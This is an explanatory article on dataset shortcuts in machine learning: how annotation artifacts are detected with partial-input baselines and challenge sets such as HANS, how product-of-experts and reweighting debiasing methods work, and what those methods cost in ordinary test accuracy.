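# Dataset debiasing methods that shifted shortcut reliance instead of removing it

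## What are dataset shortcuts, and how are they detected?

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but does not predict it reliably elsewhere. In the textbook example, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most pictures of landbirds have land, so a classifier can do well in training by using the background alone, but it then mislabels a duck in a field. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects many more cases, including medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality when diagnosing pneumonia or dementia. Ordinary training does not prevent this because it minimizes error on the training examples, whether the model uses the shortcut or the evidence it is meant to use (the core feature).

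Starting in 2019, researchers developed training methods to stop language and vision models from using known shortcuts. Many of these debiasing methods first build a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that predicts the label from the shortcut, and use its output to guide the main model's training. Scores rose on tests built to expose the targeted shortcut, but ordinary accuracy often fell, some models learned to answer against the shortcut, and errors tied to other shortcuts sometimes increased. A higher score on one test is therefore not enough to tell whether a method removed a shortcut or only shifted the model's reliance elsewhere.

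The survey uses "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that pattern. Most debiasing papers are less strict and often use "dataset bias" for both. A spurious correlation can exist without a shortcut, since a particular model may ignore a feature that predicts the label.

### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

Much of the language work used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis sentence. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence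 Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used nearly the same procedure for MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs, but took the premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, fiction and government documents. The MNLI training data covers only five of these genres. The "matched" test examples come from the same five, and the "mismatched" ones come from the other five. Accuracy on the matched examples is a typical measure of in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data drawn like the training data.

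SNLI pairs the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." with the first three hypotheses below. The other three are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Negation word? | All words from the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | no | no |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | no | no |
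| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | yes | no |
| A woman talking to two men. | entailment | no | yes |
| The woman is not alone. | entailment | yes | no |
| Two men selling bamboo sticks. | neutral | no | yes |

A model could learn to label a hypothesis as a contradiction if it contains a negation word, and as following from the premise if it uses only words from the premise. These rules give the right labels for the third and fourth rows and the wrong labels for the last two. They help in training because people who have to write three sentences quickly often make easy edits, such as adding "not" to contradict a caption or deleting words to write something that follows from it.

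In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave the name "annotation artifacts" to shortcuts created by the way a dataset is produced. Some may come from the instructions given to crowd workers. The example shown to SNLI's workers turns two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. Hypotheses that use only words from their premise are rare, but most of them are entailed. In SNLI, they make up 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, a model that answered "entailment" for every such hypothesis would be right about 96% of the time.

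Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artifacts in NLI data written by three large language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which may mean that the models write in similar ways.

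### Partial-input baselines

The easiest way to detect a shortcut is to train a classifier on too little of the input to do the task as intended. For NLI, this means training on the hypothesis and its label without the premise. If the label depended only on the relation between the two sentences, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

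Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier over single words and word pairs, this way. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% on matched MNLI, where guessing gives 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural version on ten datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI, close to fastText's results.

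To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word *w* and label *l* the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In their SNLI list, "Nobody" has a score of 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences, and "sleeping" has 0.88, since saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any caption about an activity. But Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words are infrequent, so the classifier's score comes from many small artifacts.

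A high hypothesis-only score can partly reflect ordinary world knowledge rather than shortcuts. For example, one of the ten datasets includes hypotheses like "Experts were sentient", which people can judge without a premise. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect word overlap between the premise and hypothesis.

A hypothesis-only baseline also doesn't show whether a full model uses the artifact. Gururangan and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the test data into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that DIIN relied on the artifact, but the hard examples may also require more inference. Models may also ignore a pattern that strongly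 predicts the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 10 for its label in MNLI, yet neither of the two models they tested made measurable use of it.

These artifacts still affect current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, obtained 54.3% on MNLI with a hypothesis-only classifier, then tested eight large language models on new items that none could have seen in training. Some items followed MNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. The models scored 93–98% on the cue-free items when the text was intact, so they can draw the inference without those cues. With all nouns deleted, they kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items, compared with 37–57% on the cue-free ones, which shows that they still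 benefit from the cues when other evidence is missing.

### Challenge sets and HANS

A challenge set is a test set on which following a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. Most NLI debiasing papers report results on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test three versions of the overlap shortcut, each a special case of the one before. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The subsequence heuristic applies only when those words are contiguous in the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic applies only when they also form a complete grammatical unit in the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

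The MNLI training data provides little training signal against these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the lexical overlap heuristic.

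For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000, and used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, split evenly. They picked nouns and verbs that fit together plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd.

BERT, the pretrained language model used in most of the early debiasing work, scored 84% on MNLI in their tests. On the entailed half of HANS, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics in the order above. On the non-entailed half, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT was never right when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76%, but their accuracy was almost the same on both halves,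 whereas the heuristics would produce high accuracy on the entailed half and low accuracy on the other.

The HANS templates are also easy to learn. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored about 100% on every part of HANS with no loss on MNLI. The architecture could handle these examples, but training on the original data had not taught BERT to do so. A model can therefore get a high HANS score by learning the templates.

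Baseline scores on HANS vary between papers. McCoy and colleagues' BERT averages about 55% over the whole dataset. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports 63.8% for a BERT model of the same size, and Ravuru and Srivastava's runs give about 52%. This spread makes a debiasing gain of a few points hard to interpret. Better pretraining helps. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, reached 74.5% in the 2026 runs without any debiasing. But newer models can still score poorly. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed half for LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI.

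### Datasets beyond NLI

In the fact-verification dataset FEVER, a model gets a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide. Models can often predict the label from the claim's wording alone, so Tal Schuster and colleagues built the Symmetric test set in 2019. Each claim in it appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so the claim alone carries no information about the label.

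In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images, but the question alone often suggests an answer. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example of questions that begin "What sport". Their most common answer is "tennis" in the training set of VQA-CP, a version of the VQA dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test.

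Waterbirds turns the bird example into a benchmark by placing birds on land or water backgrounds, with most training birds on the matching one. Its two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. UrbanCars, a later image dataset, has more than one shortcut at a time. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups defined by label and shortcut value. Average accuracy can be much higher. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinarily trained BERT averaged 92.6% accuracy but reached only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups defined by toxicity and the demographic identity mentioned.

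### What debiasing can do to a shortcut

Five different things can happen to a shortcut when someone trains a model to avoid it, and they call for different measurements.

The model may stop using it. The most direct check is to edit the shortcut out of an input while keeping the correct label, and see whether the prediction moves. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with a language model that rewrites the examples, and compute the change in the probability *p* that the classifier gives to the shortcut's label:

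Δp = p(shortcut's label | edited input) − p(shortcut's label | original input)

A clearly negative average means the model was using the feature. An ordinarily trained BERT relied on nine of ten candidate features in MNLI by this test, and RoBERTa relied on six. Ideally, a debiased model's average would be near zero. The edits are imperfect because removing a pattern can change other things about the sentence. A null result also applies only to the kinds of input that were edited.

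The model may instead use the shortcut less but lose accuracy. Detecting this requires measuring both in-distribution accuracy and the challenge-set score before and after debiasing. When Liu and colleagues gave less weight to training examples that could be solved from sentence length alone, BERT's accuracy on a test of misleading lengths rose only from 82.2% to 82.6%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.3%. Such a drop doesn't by itself show that the model learned the core feature less well. The shortcut gives the right answer on some ordinary test examples, so a model that stops using it may lose accuracy on them even if it has learned the core feature just as well.

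A reversed shortcut is a learned tendency to answer against the shortcut, which still relies on it. Challenge sets are bad at detecting this, because a model that treated overlap as a sign of non-entailment would score very well on the non-entailed half of HANS. The test also has to include examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. McCoy and colleagues saw something like this when they added HANS-like training examples that included non-entailed passive sentences but no entailed ones. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. Another option is to randomise the shortcut in the test set. Clark and colleagues did this with an artificial cue they had added to MNLI, so an unbiased model would assign an average probability of 33% to the label the cue indicated. On examples with a marker showing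 that the cue was unreliable, one of their debiased models assigned that label an average probability of 22.5%.

A debiasing method may reduce errors tied to the shortcut it targets while increasing errors tied to another. Detecting this takes several challenge sets, including at least one for a shortcut the method did not target. Liu and colleagues found that a method aimed at word overlap raised BERT's score on HANS, which tests for that shortcut, from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 70.1% on examples chosen because surface patterns point to the wrong label. Challenge sets can only cover shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

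Finally, the shortcut may stop affecting the model's predictions but remain in its internal representation, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. Tests of predictions cannot detect this, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the feature from those vectors. How easily the probe succeeds is called the feature's extractability. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature. For example, other work had found that pretrained BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to get verb agreement right, but after McCoy and colleagues trained it on MNLI, it still failed every time a hypothesis swapped the two.

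## How do bias-only models, products of experts and reweighting work?

In 2019, three groups of researchers proposed nearly the same way to train a model to avoid a known shortcut. Clark and colleagues described it in two stages. They first train a bias-only model on the shortcut and freeze it. They then train the main model on a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that also depends on the bias-only model's predictions. After training, they use only the main model.

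He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, used the same two stages. The "residual" is whatever the bias-only model fails to predict, which the main model has to learn. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at once. The two models can share parts such as a sentence encoder, so their method blocked the bias-only model's own loss from changing any shared parameters. Otherwise, that loss would have trained the shortcut into the main model.

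Deleting the word "not" from MNLI inputs would remove a shortcut to the label "contradiction", but it would also change what the sentences mean. He et al. argue that the feature itself is fine and only its relation to the label is unreliable, so their method leaves the input alone and tries to correct that relation.

### Building the bias-only model

For HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, Clark and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier five features of each sentence pair:

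- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise
- the percentage of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise
- the average distance between the words of one sentence and their closest matches in the other, measured with word vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings)
- the largest of those distances

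They also made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probabilities, so that training would focus on separating entailment from non-entailment. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a similar list but added a feature for whether the hypothesis forms a subtree of the premise's parse tree, which corresponds to the constituent heuristic in HANS.

Other shortcuts need other bias-only models. A hypothesis-only classifier is used for artifacts in the wording of hypotheses, and a claim-only classifier is used for FEVER. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues gave the bias-only model only the question's type, which was one of 65, such as "What color is".

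The shortcut is defined by the choice of bias-only model, and it is easy to include too much. He and colleagues tried three on MNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 52.5%, a model with handcrafted features for overlap, negation and length scored 65.4%, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored 66.1%. The handcrafted model never recognised a non-entailed example in HANS, so it clearly captured the overlap shortcut. The bag-of-words model is harder to interpret because the words in two sentences are also useful evidence of what the sentences could mean. A main model trained against it may lose some of that evidence along with the shortcut.

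### The product of experts

For each label *k*, let b_k be the bias-only model's probability and p_k the main model's. The product of experts multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), or equivalently p̂_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training minimizes −log p̂_y, where *y* is the correct label, and changes only the main model. The loss is low when the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, unless the main model strongly favors a wrong label. If the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model has to outweigh it to make the loss low.

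Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule, splitting the input into the shortcut features *s* and everything else, *r*. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label".

P(y | r, s) ∝ P(y | r) × P(s | y, r), by Bayes' rule

= P(y | r) × P(s | y), if *s* and *r* are conditionally independent given the label

∝ P(y | r) × P(y | s) / P(y), by Bayes' rule again

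In MNLI the three labels are about equally common, so P(y) can be dropped. This leaves a product of two predictions, P(y | s) from the shortcut alone and P(y | r) from everything else. If the bias-only model supplies P(y | s) and the product fits the training data, the main model must supply P(y | r), which is the prediction the researchers want.

The second line of this derivation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among examples with the same label, the shortcut carries no information about the rest of the input. Real shortcuts often violate this assumption. For instance, a long premise is more likely than a short one to contain all the words of a hypothesis, whatever the label. Clark and colleagues say the assumption will often be too strong. Their Dependent test violates it by design, and there the product of experts produced the reversed shortcut described earlier.

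Even if the independence assumption holds, the "everything else" in *r* includes any other shortcuts in the data, and the product does not discourage the main model from using them.

### The ideal main model

A model with unlimited capacity and data would drive the product towards the true label probabilities in the training distribution, P(y | x). Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, use this to state what the main model would learn in the ideal case. Since p × b has to match P(y | x),

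p*(y) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y)

Suppose that the bias-only model's probabilities for three labels are *b* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the probabilities given the whole input, P(y | x), are the same, then the input contains no evidence beyond the shortcut. Dividing P(y | x) by *b* and rescaling gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the ideal main model gives each label equal probability. Now suppose that the rest of the input contains some evidence for label 2, so that P(y | x) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The same calculation gives about (0.16, 0.63, 0.21), and the ideal main model predicts label 2.

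On data like the training data, that answer is wrong more often than not, because label 1 still has a probability of 0.6. The method therefore loses some in-distribution accuracy by design. For tasks with two labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that the ideal debiased model predicts the less probable label exactly when the bias-only model gives the more probable label a higher probability than P(y | x) does.

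The division also makes the result sensitive to errors in *b*. For the input with no evidence beyond the shortcut, the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If an overconfident bias-only model outputs (0.95, 0.025, 0.025), the ideal main model gives label 1 a probability of only 0.10. It has learned to predict against the shortcut only because the bias-only model overestimated the shortcut's reliability. An underconfident bias-only model instead leaves the main model partly reliant on the shortcut.

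This problem occurs in practice. Xiong and colleagues found that the probabilities from bias-only models commonly used for MNLI and FEVER did not match how often the models were right. When they added a calibration step between the two stages, accuracy on the challenge sets rose. One such step divides the bias-only model's scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities more accurate.

### Reweighting

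Example reweighting leaves the main model's predictions as they are and changes how much each training example counts. Clark and colleagues used it as a baseline, multiplying the ordinary loss of each example by

1 − b_y

where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. An example that the shortcut solves with 80% confidence gets a weight of 0.2. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised this into the debiased focal loss, with the weight

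(1 − b_y)^γ

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Clark's weights. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used 2 by default, which shrinks the weights of easy examples further. Xiong and colleagues discuss weighting by 1 / b_y, which has the same ideal solution as the product of experts.

### A worked example

The difference between these methods is easiest to see in the gradient on the main model's logits (its scores before the softmax). Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises a label's score and a positive one lowers it. In ordinary training, the gradient for each label is the main model's probability for that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. With the product, the formula is the same but uses the combined probabilities p̂.

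This example again uses *b* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with a main model that gives each label a probability of one third at the start of training. The last column of the table shows a different quantity, the probability that a fully trained ideal model would give label 1 if the shortcut were the only evidence and *b* were accurate.

| Method | Gradient if label 1 is correct | Gradient if label 2 is correct | Ideal probability of label 1 |
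|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Reweighting, 1 − b | (−0.13, 0.07, 0.07) | (0.30, −0.60, 0.30) | 0.47 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | (−0.03, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.27, −0.54, 0.27) | 0.16 |

When the shortcut gives the right answer on an example, all three debiasing methods shrink the gradient, so the main model learns less from that example and in effect has a smaller training set. A later method, confidence regularization, is meant to avoid this by keeping such examples at full weight and only lowering the model's target confidence on them.

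The methods differ when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Reweighting multiplies the ordinary gradient by 0.9, so it lowers the scores of labels 1 and 3 equally. The product lowers label 1 eight times as much as label 3, because the shortcut favours label 1. The product also keeps the gradient larger than in ordinary training after the main model gets the example right. If the main model has reached (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the product still gives labels 1 and 2 the same probability, 0.47, and the gradient for label 2 is −0.53, compared with −0.2 in ordinary training. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern for two labels, with a small language model that has no particular shortcut built in as the bias-only model.

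Of ten examples with this *b*, about eight have label 1, one has label 2 and one has label 3. At the start, when the main model's predictions are uniform, the product's gradients for these examples add up to zero, so the shortcut alone doesn't move the main model, as intended. The reweighted gradients add up to a small push towards label 1, a tenth of the push in ordinary training.

The last column shows the result. Under reweighting, the ideal probability of a label is proportional to its frequency times its weight. With γ = 1, that product is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for label 1 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each of the others, so label 1 ends up with a probability of 0.47 and part of the shortcut survives. With γ = 2, the products are 0.032 and 0.081, and label 1 falls to 0.16. This is well below a third, so the ideal model now predicts against the shortcut. With three labels, whenever the shortcut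 favours one and leaves the other two equally likely, γ = 1 corrects too little and γ = 2 too much. (With two labels, γ = 1 would be exactly right.) The formula can't predict the scores of real models, which have other evidence and imperfect bias-only models, but it shows that stronger down-weighting is not always better.

The extreme case is to delete every example that the bias-only model gets right, leaving only examples that contradict it. He et al. tried this as a baseline. With ordinary training, BERT's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on the lexical overlap part of HANS were 67.2 for entailment and 7.8 for non-entailment, about what a model would get by nearly always answering "entailment". After they deleted the examples that the bag-of-words model solved, BERT switched to nearly always answering "non-entailment", and the scores became 5.4 and 66.4.

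### Do the weights last?

Reweighting may also have little lasting effect on a large network. Weights matter when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, but a large network may be able to fit all of them. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed its predictions early in training, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect.

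Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and often trained for much longer than is usual in debiasing papers. For example, He and colleagues trained their debiased BERT models for only eight passes over the data. So the weights probably still had some effect in the NLI experiments, but how much may depend on when training stopped.

The product is less exposed to this problem because it changes what the main model must do to fit an example. In the worked example, the shortcut favours label 1 over label 2 by 8 to 1. To make label 2 the product's top answer, the main model's score for label 2 must exceed its score for label 1 by more than ln 8, or about 2.1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, make this argument for images. During training, their method takes the logarithm of how common each combination of label and shortcut value is, such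 as a landbird on water, and adds it to the main model's scores. For a given background, this term differs from log *b* only by a constant, so the method is the product of experts in another form. They prove that the ideal solution maximizes average accuracy across groups, with rare groups counting as much as common ones. This differs from maximizing worst-group accuracy, although the two often improve together.

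### Letting the main model adjust the bias-only model

In the plain product, the bias-only model has the same influence on every example. Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin method adds a gate, g(x), that adjusts this influence to the input:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

*h* is the main model's last hidden layer for the input, and *w* is a vector that the model learns with its other parameters. The formula keeps the gate g(x) positive, so it cannot reverse the bias-only model's ranking of the labels. A value of 1 gives the plain product, and a value near 0 gives ordinary training. Larger values sharpen the bias-only model's predictions. For example, at g = 2, the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) become about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015).

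In visual question answering, the gate learned sensible values. The most common answer to "How many" questions is "2". The gate was 5.61 for a training question about how many animals were in a picture, where the answer was 2, and 0.17 for a question about how many birds, where the answer was 17. On the VQA-CP test set, learned-mixin reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for the plain product and 39.2% for ordinary training.

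But the gate also gives the main model a way around the method. It can learn the shortcut itself and set g(x) close to 0, and the product will fit the training data just as well. For this reason, as Xiong and colleagues point out, the ideal solution P(y | x) / b(y) no longer applies. Clark and colleagues saw the gate close on a question-answering dataset, where g(x) averaged only 0.13. Their remedy, learned-mixin +H, adds a penalty to the loss:

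R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H(z) = −Σ_j z_j log z_j

H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. A gate near 0 makes the bias-only model's contribution uniform, so the penalty pushes the gate up. On the same dataset, the average rose to 5.16.

The best value for the penalty's strength, λ, varied from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments. They had no separate data with the right kind of shift, so they chose λ using the test sets. This makes this variant's scores, including 52.1% on VQA-CP, optimistic.

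### The Indicator and Excluder tests

Clark and colleagues added an artificial cue to MNLI by starting each hypothesis with a token, "0", "1" or "2", that stood for one of the three labels. The bias-only model received only this token, and the main model was a recurrent network rather than BERT. The token matches the correct label 80% of the time in the Indicator dataset but only 3% of the time in Excluder, so in Excluder it mostly rules out one label without showing which of the other two is right.

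They measured accuracy once with random tokens and once with tokens that predict the label as they do in training. A model that ignores the token should do equally well on both, so the gap between the two scores shows how much it still uses the shortcut. "Unbiased training" is a model trained with random tokens from the start.

| Method | Indicator, random tokens | Indicator, predictive tokens | Excluder, random tokens | Excluder, predictive tokens |
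|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% | 86.5% | 68.1% | 83.6% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 82.7% | 70.4% | 83.3% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8% | 77.7% | 77.9% | 78.6% |
| Unbiased training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

On Indicator, reweighting and the product both recover most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. On Excluder, reweighting barely helps. The bias-only model gives each of the two remaining labels a probability of about 0.485, so 97% of the training examples get nearly the same weight, 0.515, which makes training on them much like ordinary training. The exceptions get 0.97, less than twice as much, which can't make up for their rarity. By the formula from the worked example, when the shortcut is the only evidence, an ideal reweighted model would still give the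 excluded label a probability of only about 5.5%, or about 10% with γ = 2, still far from a third. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples free of the shortcut to learn from. The product does better because it can correct the probability of each label separately.

Even the product of experts leaves a gap of 5 points on Indicator and 3 on Excluder, so the main model still makes some use of the token. The test suits the method well, because the bias-only model receives exactly the right feature and that feature is independent of the rest of the input given the label.

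He and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI but assumed only that the shortcut was somewhere in the hypothesis. They put the name of a label at the start of each hypothesis and used a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model. When the added label was correct in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points on a test set with random labels, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. When it was correct in 100%, no method did better than guessing. The bias-only model predicts all the training examples perfectly, so the product's gradient is zero everywhere and the main model learns nothing. Reweighting the same data could not help either, because the shortcut and the core feature point to the same label in every example.

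### Later versions

The product of experts is still in use. In vision, *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the handmade bias-only model with a largely automatic one. An image-tagging model tags what is in each picture, and a language model picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, such as "couch" or "pillow" in a photo of a dog. A small trainable layer turns these tags into scores, which are added to the main model's scores during training and dropped afterwards. An extra term in the loss keeps either set of scores from dominating the other.

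In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava tested a product of experts with a bias-only model built from shortcut features that their system had found automatically. The method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by about 11 points, to 63.8%, and RoBERTa's by 3.5 points, to 78.0%. On CivilComments, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 7 points, to 66.0%, but retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%. On MNLI, the product of experts did better than retraining the last layer, which lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust.

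## What did the gains cost on ordinary test data?

Debiasing BERT against word overlap usually lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data by about one point. Clark and colleagues trained each version of the model eight times and tested it on MNLI and HANS. The last two columns show the results for each half of HANS.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
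| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% |

Reweighting gained 6.8 points on HANS and lost 0.7 on MNLI, while the product gained 5.5 and lost 1.3. The larger losses were on the entailed half of HANS, where overlap gives the right answer. For the lexical overlap heuristic, the product lowered accuracy on entailed examples from 96.3% to 53.7% and raised it on non-entailed ones from 49.0% to 81.3%. The average of the two fell from 72.7% to 67.5%, so here the product mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Its overall gain on HANS came entirely from the subsequence and constituent examples.

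The drop in score on ordinary test data was larger in question answering. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, and it can often succeed by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model scored sentences by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Learned-mixin +H, the strongest method, raised the F1 score on the adversarial passages from 42.5 to 51.8 but lowered it on ordinary SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9. The plain product scored 47.2 on the adversarial passages and 78.6 on ordinary SQuAD. Both methods lost about one point on ordinary SQuAD for every two they gained on the adversarial passages.

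That bias-only model ignored pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never share those with the question. When Clark and colleagues used a version without this adjustment, learned-mixin +H reached only 48.3 on the adversarial passages and fell further on ordinary ones, to 74.1. A bias-only model that fits the shortcut less closely can therefore lead to a larger drop on ordinary passages and a smaller gain on adversarial ones.

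Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared BERT with InferSent, an older and weaker recurrent model, and found that how much performance drops on ordinary test data also depends on the main model. "Hard" examples are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Main model and training data | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Challenge set | Accuracy on challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Product of experts | 84.5% → 84.2% | HANS | 61.9% → 66.3% |
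| BERT, MNLI | Debiased focal loss | 84.5% → 84.0% | HANS | 61.9% → 69.3% |
| BERT, FEVER | Product of experts | 86.0% → 86.5% | Symmetric | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| BERT, FEVER | Debiased focal loss | 86.0% → 83.1% | Symmetric | 56.5% → 64.0% |
| BERT, SNLI | Product of experts | 90.5% → 90.1% | Hard SNLI | 80.5% → 82.2% |
| InferSent, SNLI | Product of experts | 84.2% → 80.4% | Hard SNLI | 68.9% → 73.7% |
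| InferSent, SNLI | Debiased focal loss | 84.2% → 73.5% | Hard SNLI | 68.9% → 73.1% |

With BERT, the product did not lower accuracy on FEVER and lowered it by less than half a point on the other two datasets. With InferSent, the focal loss lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. Hard examples make up about a third of the SNLI test set, so these averages imply that InferSent's accuracy on the easy examples fell from about 92% to about 74%. Stronger down-weighting also reduced ordinary test accuracy more. Raising γ from 2 to 3 improved BERT's HANS score from 69.3% to 72.0% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%.

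### Why ordinary accuracy fell

A model that ignores useful information should be expected to lose some accuracy on ordinary test data. Suppose the core feature determines the label in 80% of examples and leaves an even choice between two labels in the rest. A model that uses only the core feature will be right 90% of the time. If a shortcut points to the right label in 80% of the undecided cases, a model that also uses the shortcut will be right 96% of the time. The first model is 6 points worse on ordinary data even though it has learned the core feature equally well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) presents a formal model of this effect, in which shortcuts carry extra information about the label when the core feature doesn't fully determine it, so making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary data.

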